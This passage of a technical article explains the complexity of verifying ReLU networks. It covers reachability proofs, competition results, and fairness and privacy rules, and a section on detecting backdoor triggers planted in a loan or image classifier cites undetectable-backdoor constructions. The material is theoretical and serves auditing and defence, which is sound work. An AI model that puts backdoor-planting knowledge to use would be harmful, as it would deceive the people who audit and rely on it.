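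Vehicle is a higher-level language whose compiler produces queries of this kind. An engineer can write the rule in feet and feet per second, with named quantities and an explicit "for all", and the compiler converts a score of 1,500 to 3.991. Vehicle can also turn a rule into a penalty for use in training, or pass a verified rule to a proof assistant as one step in a proof about the whole aircraft. Vehicle makes rules easier to write correctly, but the verifier still receives ordinary queries. The compiler rejects properties whose quantifiers alternate, such as the bank's free-field rule, because it cannot translate them.

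### Why reachability is in NP

Each of these queries is a reachability question: does some allowed input lead to an output in a given region? Proving that the problem is in NP requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues (2017), in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, used the obvious certificate, the input itself. But an input consists of real numbers, which may need any number of digits, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the proof did not show that a short input always exists.

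Their own certificate is a list of which ReLU units are on. Suppose a unit receives the weighted sum s and outputs y. Given the list, one can replace the unit by linear conditions:

- If the unit is on, s ≥ 0 and y = s.
- If the unit is off, s ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Together with the conditions on the input and output, these form a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Suppose we ask whether any application can reach a score of 60 in the small loan network, whose score is max(0, s) − max(0, s − 100). The certificate is a guess of two bits, one for each unit. If we guess that the first unit is on and the second is off, we get 0 ≤ s ≤ 100, score = s and score ≥ 60, which s = 60 solves.

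A later version of the proof, Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also filled the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with a polynomially bounded number of digits, so a short input exists.

The proof shows that all of the difficulty lies in guessing which units are on. Checking a network with k ReLU units takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so the problem is in P if k stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows. If every unit is an identity unit, which outputs its weighted sum unchanged, there is nothing to guess and a single linear program is enough. But such a network computes only a single linear function, so it can't do most of what people want from a neural network.

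### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Proving that reachability is NP-hard requires a way of turning any formula into a network. Wurm's clause-counting network, which also supplied the value g in the reduction for the income rule, does this in two hidden layers. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c).

The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The complication is that inputs can also take values in between. The first hidden layer gives each literal (a variable or its negation) a value between 0 and 1, using two ReLU units:

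value of a = 2·max(0, a − ½) − 2·max(0, a − 1)

value of not a = 2·max(0, ½ − a) − 2·max(0, −a)

The literal "a" has value 0 up to a = ½, rises to 1 at a = 1 and stays there. The literal "not a" has value 1 up to a = 0, falls to 0 at a = ½ and stays there, so the two are never both positive. For each clause, the second hidden layer adds the values of the three literals and caps the sum t at 1 by computing max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), which again takes two units. The output unit adds up the clauses. Apart from the inputs, the network has four units per variable, two per clause and one for the output, for a total of 19 here.

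| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher output than inputs of exactly 0 or 1. To see this, we round each input to 0 or 1, with ½ going to 0, and consider a clause that is false after rounding. If it contains a, then the input a was at most ½, so the literal a has value 0. If it contains "not a", then the input a was above ½, so the literal "not a" has value 0. Every literal in the clause has value 0, so the clause adds nothing to the output. Each of the other clauses adds at most 1, so the output never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. In the third row, the input rounds to (1, 1, 0), which satisfies two clauses, and the output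 is 1.4.

With m clauses, the output can reach m if some assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise it never exceeds m − 1. A program can build the network in time proportional to the length of the formula. A fast, exact method for reachability would therefore also decide satisfiability quickly, so reachability is NP-hard.

The 2017 hardness proof also mishandled inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues attached a small test to each input that was supposed to pass only values within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that for small ε the value 2ε also passes, and in fact so does every value from 0 to 1. They replaced the test with |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1 and can be computed by two ReLU units. Katz and colleagues fixed the error differently in an extended version of their paper.

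### Simpler networks and richer rules

The rule in this proof, "the output stays below m", has the same form as the ACAS Xu rule. It needs only one comparison with a constant because the network's weights encode the whole formula. Even the simplest useful constraint language leads to an NP-hard reachability problem, so only restrictions on the network can make verification easier. In contrast, an engineer who adds a rule layer to a classifier can make the search for an allowed label set easy by choosing a simpler constraint language.

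Many natural restrictions on the network don't help either. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For inputs between 0 and 1, their network computes

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − t),

where the first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the clauses. Here t is the sum of a clause's literals, and the literal "not x" simply counts as 1 − x. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each unsatisfied clause then subtracts 1. In the example above, the output is 1.5 at (0, 1, 0) but 0.5 at (1, 1, 0). Asking whether the output can equal n/2 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable, and for the example this takes only nine hidden units.

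Reachability also remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive c and d, though the construction used to prove this needs more layers. Limiting each unit to two incoming connections also leaves the problem NP-hard.

Since the simplest rule is already hard, one can ask how much harder richer rules are. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that any quantifier-free linear rule reduces to reachability, however many comparisons it joins with "and", "or" and "not". For a ReLU network, one can see why by moving the rule into the network. Their example asks whether the output y can lie between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 0 and 0.25. Consider

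v = max( min(y − 0.5, 0.75 − y), min(y, 0.25 − y) ).

Each comparison is now a number that is at least 0 when the comparison holds. "And" takes the smaller of two such numbers and "or" takes the larger, so v is at least 0 exactly when y lies in one of the two ranges. For example, v is 0.1 at y = 0.6 and −0.1 at y = 0.4. ReLU units can compute both operations, because max(p, q) = p + max(0, q − p) and min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q). Adding a few units for each "and" or "or" therefore turns the original question into whether v can reach 0.

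Rules about two runs of a network fit the same scheme, because two copies of the network side by side form one larger network. The additions in VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore do not change the complexity class of linear rules, although they may make a large difference to a particular verifier. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks. These queries resemble the bank's income rule and came only in the new format. Four tools answered all 50, and every answer was a counterexample.

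### Random noise on the weights

The networks in these proofs have weights such as ½ and 1 that fit together exactly, as the weights of a trained network never would. The hardness may depend on this exact fit. The simplex method for linear programs is a precedent, since it takes exponential time on some carefully built instances. Using an approach called smoothed analysis, Spielman and Teng showed that small random changes to the numbers make its expected running time polynomial.

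*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies a model in which an adversary picks a ReLU network and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise. The paper shows that when the original weights lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2048, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every original network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which no hidden unit has more than three inputs.

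The clause-counting network would not be enough to prove this. Its maximum output may differ by only 1 between a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one, and in a large network the accumulated noise could hide that difference. Soltanalian started instead from a theorem of Håstad, by which it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment fully satisfies from formulas in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. He built a network with four ReLU units per clause whose maximum output is

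(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can break. The maximum is m/3 for formulas of the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.0167m, on each side. By his bounds, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The margin and the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

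The theorem concerns the worst-case original network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check. The worst case matters if a network's supplier would prefer that nobody could check it. The bank could not count on making such a network checkable by adding a little noise to its weights.

### What verifiers achieve

Reluplex extends the simplex method to ReLU units. It lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input, fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits the unit into on and off cases only when the fixes keep failing. Verification times for the original ACAS Xu rules ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

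In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all of them and found that the rule held in 139 and failed in 47. Many of the proofs took α,β-CROWN about two seconds. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The table gives the best result on some of the benchmarks.

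| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Time per query | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded formulas) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 89% |
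| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |

The overall figure of 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Almost a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers, but the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed queries that a simple method could already prove. The number of parameters is also a weak indicator of difficulty. The largest network in the table has a perfect result, but some of its 18 queries let only a single pixel vary.

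### Why practice can beat the worst case

ACAS Xu is easier to check than you would expect for a network with 300 units, because it has only five inputs. 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. But with five inputs, a layer of 50 units can cut a region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six such layers allow at most about 10³⁸ combinations. That is still too many to list, so a verifier instead computes bounds for a whole box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the rule holds, it cuts the box in two and tries again. With five inputs, the boxes soon become small enough for the bounds to be conclusive. The networks in the hardness proofs have one input per variable, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

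Image networks have thousands of inputs, but the usual rule only lets each pixel change very slightly, for instance by 1/255 of its range. Over such a small region many units are stable, meaning they stay on throughout or off throughout, and the verifier never has to split on them. ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network so that fewer units are stable. The rewritten network computes the same function, but the same rule becomes harder to verify, so the difficulty can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes.

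Counterexamples are often much easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a violation by following gradients, then tries to prove the rule from bounds without case splitting. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). The difference is clearest on the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas as networks, much as the hardness proof does. Two tools, NNV and n2v, found satisfying inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

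Four tools solved all 100 formulas. This doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, because the formulas have at most 100 variables, and ordinary satisfiability solvers handle random formulas of that size easily. The benchmark is meant to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

### Where verifiers stop

The limits show most clearly in work on image classifiers that their developers train to be provably robust. For six such networks, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images, and it ran out of time on 5 per cent of the 60,000 queries. The rate was highest for the wider of two networks trained on the same images with the same permitted pixel change:

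| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

We can't tell from these results which network is more robust. The narrower one looks more robust, but if all the unanswered queries turned out to be safe, the wider one would reach 74.6 per cent and the narrower one 72.6 per cent. The competition took 60 queries from this collection, including 18 that had timed out, and the best tool answered 63 per cent of the 60.

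Robustness rules for images are also much narrower than the ACAS Xu rules. An ACAS Xu rule covers every situation in which, for example, the intruder is far away and slow. An image rule typically covers only tiny changes to one picture, because nobody knows how to write "every picture of a stop sign" as linear inequalities on pixels. A network can therefore pass thousands of these checks and still misclassify a new photograph.

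Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Running the network on a supposed counterexample easily shows whether it is false, but a false proof is harder to detect. On two small vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 rules held, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition is unlikely to reveal any false proofs among ACT's answers.

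Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. Some of these proofs may have to be extremely long, because if every safe network had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

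## Backdoors, fairness and privacy

An auditor who examines the bank's loan network will want to know whether the score stays in range, but also whether an applicant's health record affects the decision, whether an outsider who sees only the score could work out what was in the application, and whether whoever supplied the training data planted a trigger that forces approval. Wurm turned such questions into precise decision problems for ReLU networks. Some compare two runs of the network, and some switch between "for all" and "there is". The number of switches largely determines how hard the problem is.

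### From quantifiers to complexity classes

The connection comes from the logic of real addition. Its sentences describe real numbers using addition, comparison, rational coefficients, "and", "or", "not" and the two quantifiers, but not multiplication of one variable by another. An example is "For every x there is a y with y + y = x". Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, gave an algorithm that decides whether any such sentence is true. They also showed that a sentence keeps its truth value when each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rational numbers. Their best method needs exponential memory when the number of alternations between quantifiers is unlimited. Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that deciding sentences with k − 1 alternations is complete for level k of the polynomial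 hierarchy.

Wurm observed that a ReLU network translates into this logic almost directly. Each unit's formula joins the linear conditions for "on" and "off" from Sälzer and Lange's proof by "or", and the network's formula joins the unit formulas by "and". Its length grows in proportion to the size of the network. It has a new variable for every unit but needs no new alternation, because the input determines every unit's value. A "there is" rule becomes "there are an input and unit values that fit the network and satisfy the condition". A "for all" rule becomes "for all inputs and unit values, if the values fit the network, the condition holds". The sentence therefore has the same quantifier pattern as the rule, so by Sontag's theorem the problem is no higher than the corresponding level. This works only if the rule quantifies over inputs. Rules about faulty or repaired weights multiply unknown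 weights by unknown values, which the logic of real addition cannot express.

The quantifiers give only an upper bound on a problem's complexity, so the problem may be easier than this bound. Ruling that out requires a separate hardness proof. The table shows where such a proof exists.

| Question about the network | Quantifiers | Level | As hard as the level allows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference: do secret inputs never affect the output? | For all pairs of inputs | First | Proved |
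| Monotonicity: does a higher income never lower the score? | For all pairs of inputs | First | Proved |
| Counterfactual fairness: does switching a protected attribute never change the decision? | For all inputs | First | Proved |
| Inversion: are all inputs with a given output close together? | For all pairs of inputs | First | Proved |
| Trigger from a finite alphabet: does some patch force one class? | There is a patch, for all inputs | Second | Proved |
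| Trigger with real values | There is a patch, for all inputs | Second | Open |
| Universal vulnerability: can a small change alter the class of every input? | For all inputs, there is a change | Second | Open |
| Group closeness: does every member of one group have a close match in the other? | For all members, there is a match | Second | Conjectured |
| Watermark removal: can a thief keep a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs but lose its hidden signature? | There is a network, for all inputs | Second, for weights of limited length | Conjectured |

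All four first-level problems are co-NP-complete, like the range rule.

### Two copies with tied inputs

Suppose the small loan network also reads a health score h between 0 and 1. It computes s = income − debts − 2h and then, as before, max(0, s) − max(0, s − 100). To find out whether h affects the score, the auditor builds a larger network from two copies. Both copies read the same income and debts, but one reads h and the other reads a separate input h′. The larger network outputs the difference

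D = score(income, debts, h) − score(income, debts, h′).

Non-interference holds if D is never positive. Negative values need no separate check, since swapping h and h′ would make them positive. The question about pairs of applications is now an ordinary reachability query about whether D can exceed 0 in one network with four inputs. Here it can. With an income of 50 and no debts, h = 0 gives a score of 50 and h′ = 1 gives 48, so D is 2.

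To prove that non-interference is hard to check, Wurm reused the value g from the reduction for the income rule. This value is always 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise takes both 0 and 1. When every input is secret, non-interference means that the output is constant, so an exact checker would decide satisfiability.

The privacy question can also be written with two copies of the model. Suppose an outsider learns that an application's score lies in a region B. If all applications with scores in B are within δ of each other, the outsider knows the application to within δ. The query is whether two applications with scores in B can be more than δ apart. Finding such a pair is weak reassurance, because all the other applications with scores in B might be nearly identical.

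For the hardness proof, Wurm adds an input that the network ignores. If any application reaches B, two applications that differ widely in the ignored input both reach it. If no application reaches B, the condition holds because there is nothing to compare. The proof therefore depends on regions that no application reaches, and such regions don't matter for privacy. Wurm leaves open whether the problem stays hard when some application reaches B.

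*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses two copies of a network to check robustness around a single input. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a general method for checking rules that relate several inputs. A small network before the copies generates the related inputs, and another after them checks the outputs. For the income rule, the first small network takes two incomes and passes the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other. For fairness, it generates one version of the input for each value of the sensitive attribute. Any verifier that accepts networks of this shape can then check the rule.

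Boetius and Leue also point out that defining global robustness as "any two similar inputs receive the same class" forces the network to give every input the same class, because a chain of similar inputs connects any input to any other. A usable rule must allow the scores to change a little, or let the network mark some inputs as too close to call.

A verifier can lose a lot of precision if it treats the copies separately. In the example, it would bound each score between 0 and 100, and so could only bound D between −100 and 100. Tracking the difference between the copies gives a tighter bound. The two values of s differ by at most 2, so each ReLU unit's output also differs by at most 2 between the copies. D is the difference for one unit minus the difference for the other, so it lies between −4 and 4.

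*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens such bounds by splitting on the sign of a difference. If s is at least as large in the copy with h as in the copy with h′, both units' differences lie between 0 and 2, so D lies between −2 and 2. The opposite case gives the same bounds, and 2 is the true maximum. On 817 global robustness problems, the paper's tool, SABRE, was faster and solved more than methods that split individual units into on and off. SABRE is sound but incomplete, because the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether either unit is on.

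### Searching for a trigger

In an image, a backdoor trigger is typically a small patch of fixed pixels that makes the network assign one class regardless of the rest of the image. In the loan network, it is an entry in the free field. The auditor asks whether any patch causes every input containing it to receive the target class. Wurm assumes that the auditor knows which part of the input the patch covers and that the patch's values come from a finite set.

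Wurm proves that this question is complete for the second level by a reduction from a standard complete problem for that level. The problem is to decide, for a formula whose variables fall into two groups, u and v, whether there is a choice of u for which no choice of v satisfies all the clauses. The reduction takes the clause-counting network, whose output M is the number of the m clauses that hold, and adds another output with the constant value m − ½. The network returns class 2 if the constant is larger than M. The patch covers the u inputs and may contain only 0s and 1s.

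Take the two clauses

(not u or v) and (not u or not v).

If u = 1, one clause always fails, so M is at most 1 for every v. This is below the constant 1.5, so the patch u = 1 forces class 2. If u = 0, both clauses hold, so M is 2 and the network returns class 1. In general, a patch forces class 2 exactly when it encodes a choice of u for which no v satisfies the formula.

An auditor with a complete robustness verifier could solve the trigger problem by fixing each possible patch in turn and checking whether any input escapes the target class. For a free field with eight characters from an alphabet of 36, this could take 2.8 trillion queries. Choosing each query based on earlier answers might reduce that number. But if the number of queries were always bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, the trigger problem would be in Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can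 solve if it can query an NP solver. Since the trigger problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would then collapse to Pᴺᴾ. Wurm calls backdoor detection "provably harder" than robustness certification, but the proof depends on this collapse not happening.

Scanners such as Neural Cleanse search for triggers by following gradients, so they treat the patch as a list of real numbers, which can change whether a trigger exists. For example, both u = 0 and u = 1 satisfy the single clause (u or not u), so M is 1, which exceeds the constant ½, and neither value is a trigger. But at u = ½ the clause-counting network gives both "u" and "not u" the value 0, so M is 0 and the patch forces class 2. A scanner that allows real values would report this patch as a trigger, even though nobody could enter ½ in the form.

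Wurm suggests this may explain why scanners are known to report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation fits codes and text better than photographs, because a pixel usually has 256 levels and an attacker can come very close to ½. With real-valued patches, the trigger problem still belongs to the second level, but values like ½ break the hardness proof, and nobody has found another.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular backdoor may still be easy to find. Wurm contrasts them with a 2022 construction by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, which plants a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

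The free-field rule also has a weakness unrelated to computation. It forbids only triggers that work on every application. A network with a trigger that works on 99.9 per cent of them obeys the rule, even though that trigger would be nearly as useful to an attacker.

### Exact independence and closeness

Non-interference has a more serious weakness as a specification. A trained network that reads a secret input will almost certainly give it some weight, because secrets tend to correlate with something in the training data. This breaks the rule, even if the output changes by only a thousandth of a point. A network that doesn't read the secret satisfies the rule automatically, even if it can infer the secret from a postcode. Boetius and Leue raise the same objection to dependency fairness, which requires that changing only a sensitive attribute never changes the class. A developer can satisfy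 it by withholding the attribute, but this does not make the decisions fair.

The auditor could fix this by allowing a tolerance, so that two applications differing only in the health score must never receive scores more than 2 points apart. The loan network above would then pass. The verifier now checks whether D can exceed 2 instead of 0, so the rule still has only "for all" quantifiers and checking it remains in co-NP. The problem is still co-NP-hard because the network in Wurm's proof takes both values 0 and 1 when the formula is satisfiable, which breaks a tolerance of ½. The global robustness rule that Fukuda and colleagues check has the same form, but it compares similar inputs instead of inputs that share a public part.

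Wurm writes that practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, and that specifying this takes one more quantifier alternation than exact non-interference. This is too pessimistic when each application has a natural counterpart, as it does here. An auditor who can state a rule about each application and its counterpart should do so, because existing verifiers can check it.

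The extra alternation is needed when the auditor compares groups whose members have no natural counterparts, such as people whose records were in the training data and people whose records weren't. Wurm's rule for this case requires that for every member of each group, some member of the other receives an output within δ. This means the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs is at most δ. A counterexample is a person with no close match in the other group. The problem is at the second level because proving a violation requires both exhibiting that person and ruling out every possible match.

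Wurm conjectures that the problem is complete for that level. Proving this is difficult in a similar way to the case of real-valued patches, because the possible matches range over real numbers.

The distance is easier to compute for a network with a single output, such as the bank's. If linear inequalities define each group and confine it to a bounded region, the group's scores fill an interval, because a ReLU network has no jumps. The distance between two intervals is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends. If one group's scores run from 0 to 92 and the other's from 5 to 100, these gaps are 5 and 8, so the distance is 8. A verifier can find the four ends with a modest number of range queries. Therefore, unless the hierarchy collapses, the conjecture can hold only because of networks with several outputs.

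Group closeness is also weaker than the guarantee Wurm describes, that no observer can separate the groups by more than δ from the outputs alone. It compares only which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. Suppose applicants in both groups can receive any score from 0 to 100, but most of one group score above 60 and most of the other below. The distance between the groups is 0, yet one group gets most of the loans, and a high score is strong evidence of which group an applicant belongs to.

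### Rules about proportions

Demographic parity constrains frequencies directly. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) define it as requiring that the approval rate in a disadvantaged group, divided by the rate in an advantaged group, be at least some threshold, commonly 0.8. Approval rates of 48 and 57 per cent give a ratio of 0.84, which passes. The specification depends on a probability distribution over applicants as well as on the network, so the same network may stop meeting it if the bank's customers change.

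Computing a proportion exactly amounts to counting, which can be hard. If the clause-counting network's inputs may only be 0 or 1, the number of inputs with output m is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, and computing this number is #P-complete. Baluta, Shen and colleagues proved in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019) that counting is #P-hard for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Marzari and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program that could obtain exact counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes the search for a trigger.

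In September 2026 Wurm listed the counting versions of his problems as open and expected those at the first level to be #P-complete. In October, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, including Wurm, proved a result of this kind for networks with one input and only three units per layer, but many layers (*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, 2026). The input encodes a whole truth assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The layers read the digits one by one and check the clauses.

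Counting how many of these encoded inputs give output 0 is #P-complete. Deciding whether more than half of them do is complete for PP, the class of majority questions. A rule that only limits the failure rate can therefore also be hard to check, even though checking it doesn't require an exact count. Having few input variables, which helps verifiers with ACAS Xu, does not make such questions easy when the network is deep. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the two counting results extend to all inputs between 0 and 1.

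An estimate can be much easier to obtain. About 10,000 random applications are enough to estimate an approval rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the network is. That may be all an auditor needs for demographic parity. Sampling works badly for rare failures, though, because 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss a failure caused by one application in a billion. Baluta and colleagues showed that no fast randomised algorithm can guarantee a small relative error for every network unless such algorithms can solve all NP problems. Such a guarantee would require distinguishing zero violations from one, which is enough to decide satisfiability.

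With a satisfiability solver, however, a good relative estimate takes few calls. Baluta and colleagues encode the network and the property as a formula, then use random conditions to divide its solutions into many small buckets of similar size. They use the solver to list the solutions in one bucket, then multiply the count by the number of buckets. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Exact counting is thus at least as hard as finding a trigger, but approximate counting appears easier, since no polynomial number of solver calls is known to be enough to decide whether a trigger exists.

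The NPAQ tool completed 97.1 per cent of 1,056 counts on 84 binarized networks, with a 24-hour limit for each count. The networks had at most 51,410 parameters. At its default settings, the tool guarantees a count within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, with 80 per cent confidence. In one experiment, it counted how many ways of flipping pixels in a 10 × 10 black-and-white image of a digit would change a network's classification. For the most accurate of four networks, 13 per cent of the changes to at most two pixels changed the classification, as did 39 per cent of the changes to exactly five pixels. The 39 per cent figure is less reliable because 17 of the 30 counts behind it timed out.

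NPAQ can also count the inputs on which a known trigger works. Baluta and colleagues found that a trigger's success rate on test images could differ considerably from its rate over all possible inputs. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has a harder problem, because each candidate patch needs its own count.

Boetius and colleagues instead compute bounds that hold with certainty. Their method divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to find boxes in which the network approves everyone or rejects everyone. Adding up the probabilities of these boxes gives a lower and an upper bound on the approval rate, and splitting the undecided boxes tightens both. Suppose the method finds that the network approves between 47 and 48 per cent of the disadvantaged group and between 56 and 57 per cent of the advantaged one. The ratio is then at least 47/57, or 0.82, so the network passes even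 though some boxes remain undecided.

The method took 21 seconds on average to answer a set of questions about how often ACAS Xu networks are robust, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of bounds but chooses its cuts to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A definite answer can take more computation when a network is very close to the threshold. If the true ratio is exactly at the threshold of 0.8, the bounds may keep tightening forever without showing whether the network passes.

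## Weight faults, smooth activations and bit-level rules

A verifier normally treats a network's weights as exact constants and only the inputs as unknown. But radiation or an attacker can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and an analog chip stores each weight as a physical quantity, which is only approximate. Suppose the bank runs its loan network on such a chip and knows each weight to within 1 per cent. It wants to know whether any valid application could score above 100 for some choice of weights within these limits.

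The question of whether there are weights and an input such that the output is forbidden is as simple in logical form as reachability. It is probably harder to answer, though, because it involves products of unknown weights and unknown values.

### Faults in stored weights

The effect is clearest in a network of identity units, for which a single linear program is enough if the weights are fixed. Wurm lets each stored weight vary within its own interval and lets several connections share a stored weight, as in a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights at every position in an image. Networks with both of these features can encode equations.

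Take a network whose only input is fixed at 1. A connection with weight x leads from this input to a unit, so the unit's value is also x. A sum such as x + y = z is a linear equation between unit values, and the definition of the forbidden region can simply include it. To express x · y = 1, Wurm adds another stored weight q, which two connections read:

- One connection leads from the unit with value x to a new unit, whose value is therefore q · x.
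- The other leads from the input to another new unit, whose value is therefore q.

The forbidden region requires q = y and q · x = 1, which together mean that x · y = 1.

Sums and reciprocals are enough to build any polynomial equation. The reciprocal of 1/x − 1/(x + 1) is x² + x, and subtracting x leaves x². Squares then give products, because x · y is half of (x + y)² − x² − y². The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. The class of problems that reduce to it, written ∃ℝ, contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Wurm proved that the weight-fault problem is complete for ∃ℝ, both for identity units and for ReLU units.

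An example shows why the usual NP certificate fails. If the forbidden region requires x · y = 1 and x + x = y, the only positive solution is x = 1/√2 and y = √2. A fault can therefore lead to the forbidden region, but its weights have infinitely many digits. Unlike a linear program, a system of polynomial equations can have solutions but no short ones. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, although most complexity theorists expect it to be.

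The weight-fault problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even on a more precise chip, where no weight can vary by more than 1/Pᶜ. Here P is the number of stored weights and c is any fixed constant, so for 1,000 weights and c = 3 the limit is a billionth. Wurm's proof uses a theorem of Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth, which shows that the equations stay just as hard when each unknown is confined to a given short interval. In the example, knowing that x lies between 0.707 and 0.708 does not make the equations linear, because the points with x · y = 1 form a curve and any short piece of it is still curved.

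Precision does help if an approximate answer is good enough. Let x = x₀ + a and y = y₀ + b, where x₀ and y₀ are the intended values and the deviations a and b are at most δ in size. Then

x · y = x₀y₀ + x₀b + y₀a + ab.

Only the last term is not linear in the deviations, and its size is at most δ². If the deviations are at most a thousandth, dropping this term changes the product by at most a millionth. The hardness proof works because its forbidden region is defined by exact equations, for which even an error of a millionth matters.

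Many complete verifiers translate a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear conditions and a yes-or-no variable for each unit. Adding the weights as variables would make these conditions nonlinear, because they would contain products of two unknowns. Wurm points out that no polynomial-size translation into a mixed-integer linear program can work unless ∃ℝ equals NP. He suggests polynomial optimisation methods instead, such as splitting the weight intervals into ever smaller boxes, but these may never reach a definite answer. In practice, engineers protect the memory that stores the weights with redundancy and error-correcting codes.

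The theorem concerns weights that vary continuously, as they do on analog chips. Digital memory is easier to handle because it holds a finite number of bits. A certificate can list the flipped bits and the on-off pattern of the units, and a linear program can then check it, so the problem is in NP. If only one bit can flip, a verifier can try every case. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, which at 32 bits each gives 416,000 possible flips. At two seconds per query, checking one rule against all of them would take just under ten days.

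For continuous faults, Wurm leaves two simpler cases open. In the first, only one weight can vary. In the second, every weight can vary but no two connections share a weight, so his construction for x · y = 1 cannot be used.

### Repairing a network

When a network fails verification, developers may prefer to repair it by changing a few weights. In Wurm's version of the problem, they can change at most k weights, and the rule must then hold on every input. The condition "there are new weights such that for all inputs the output is allowed" alternates an existential and a universal quantifier.

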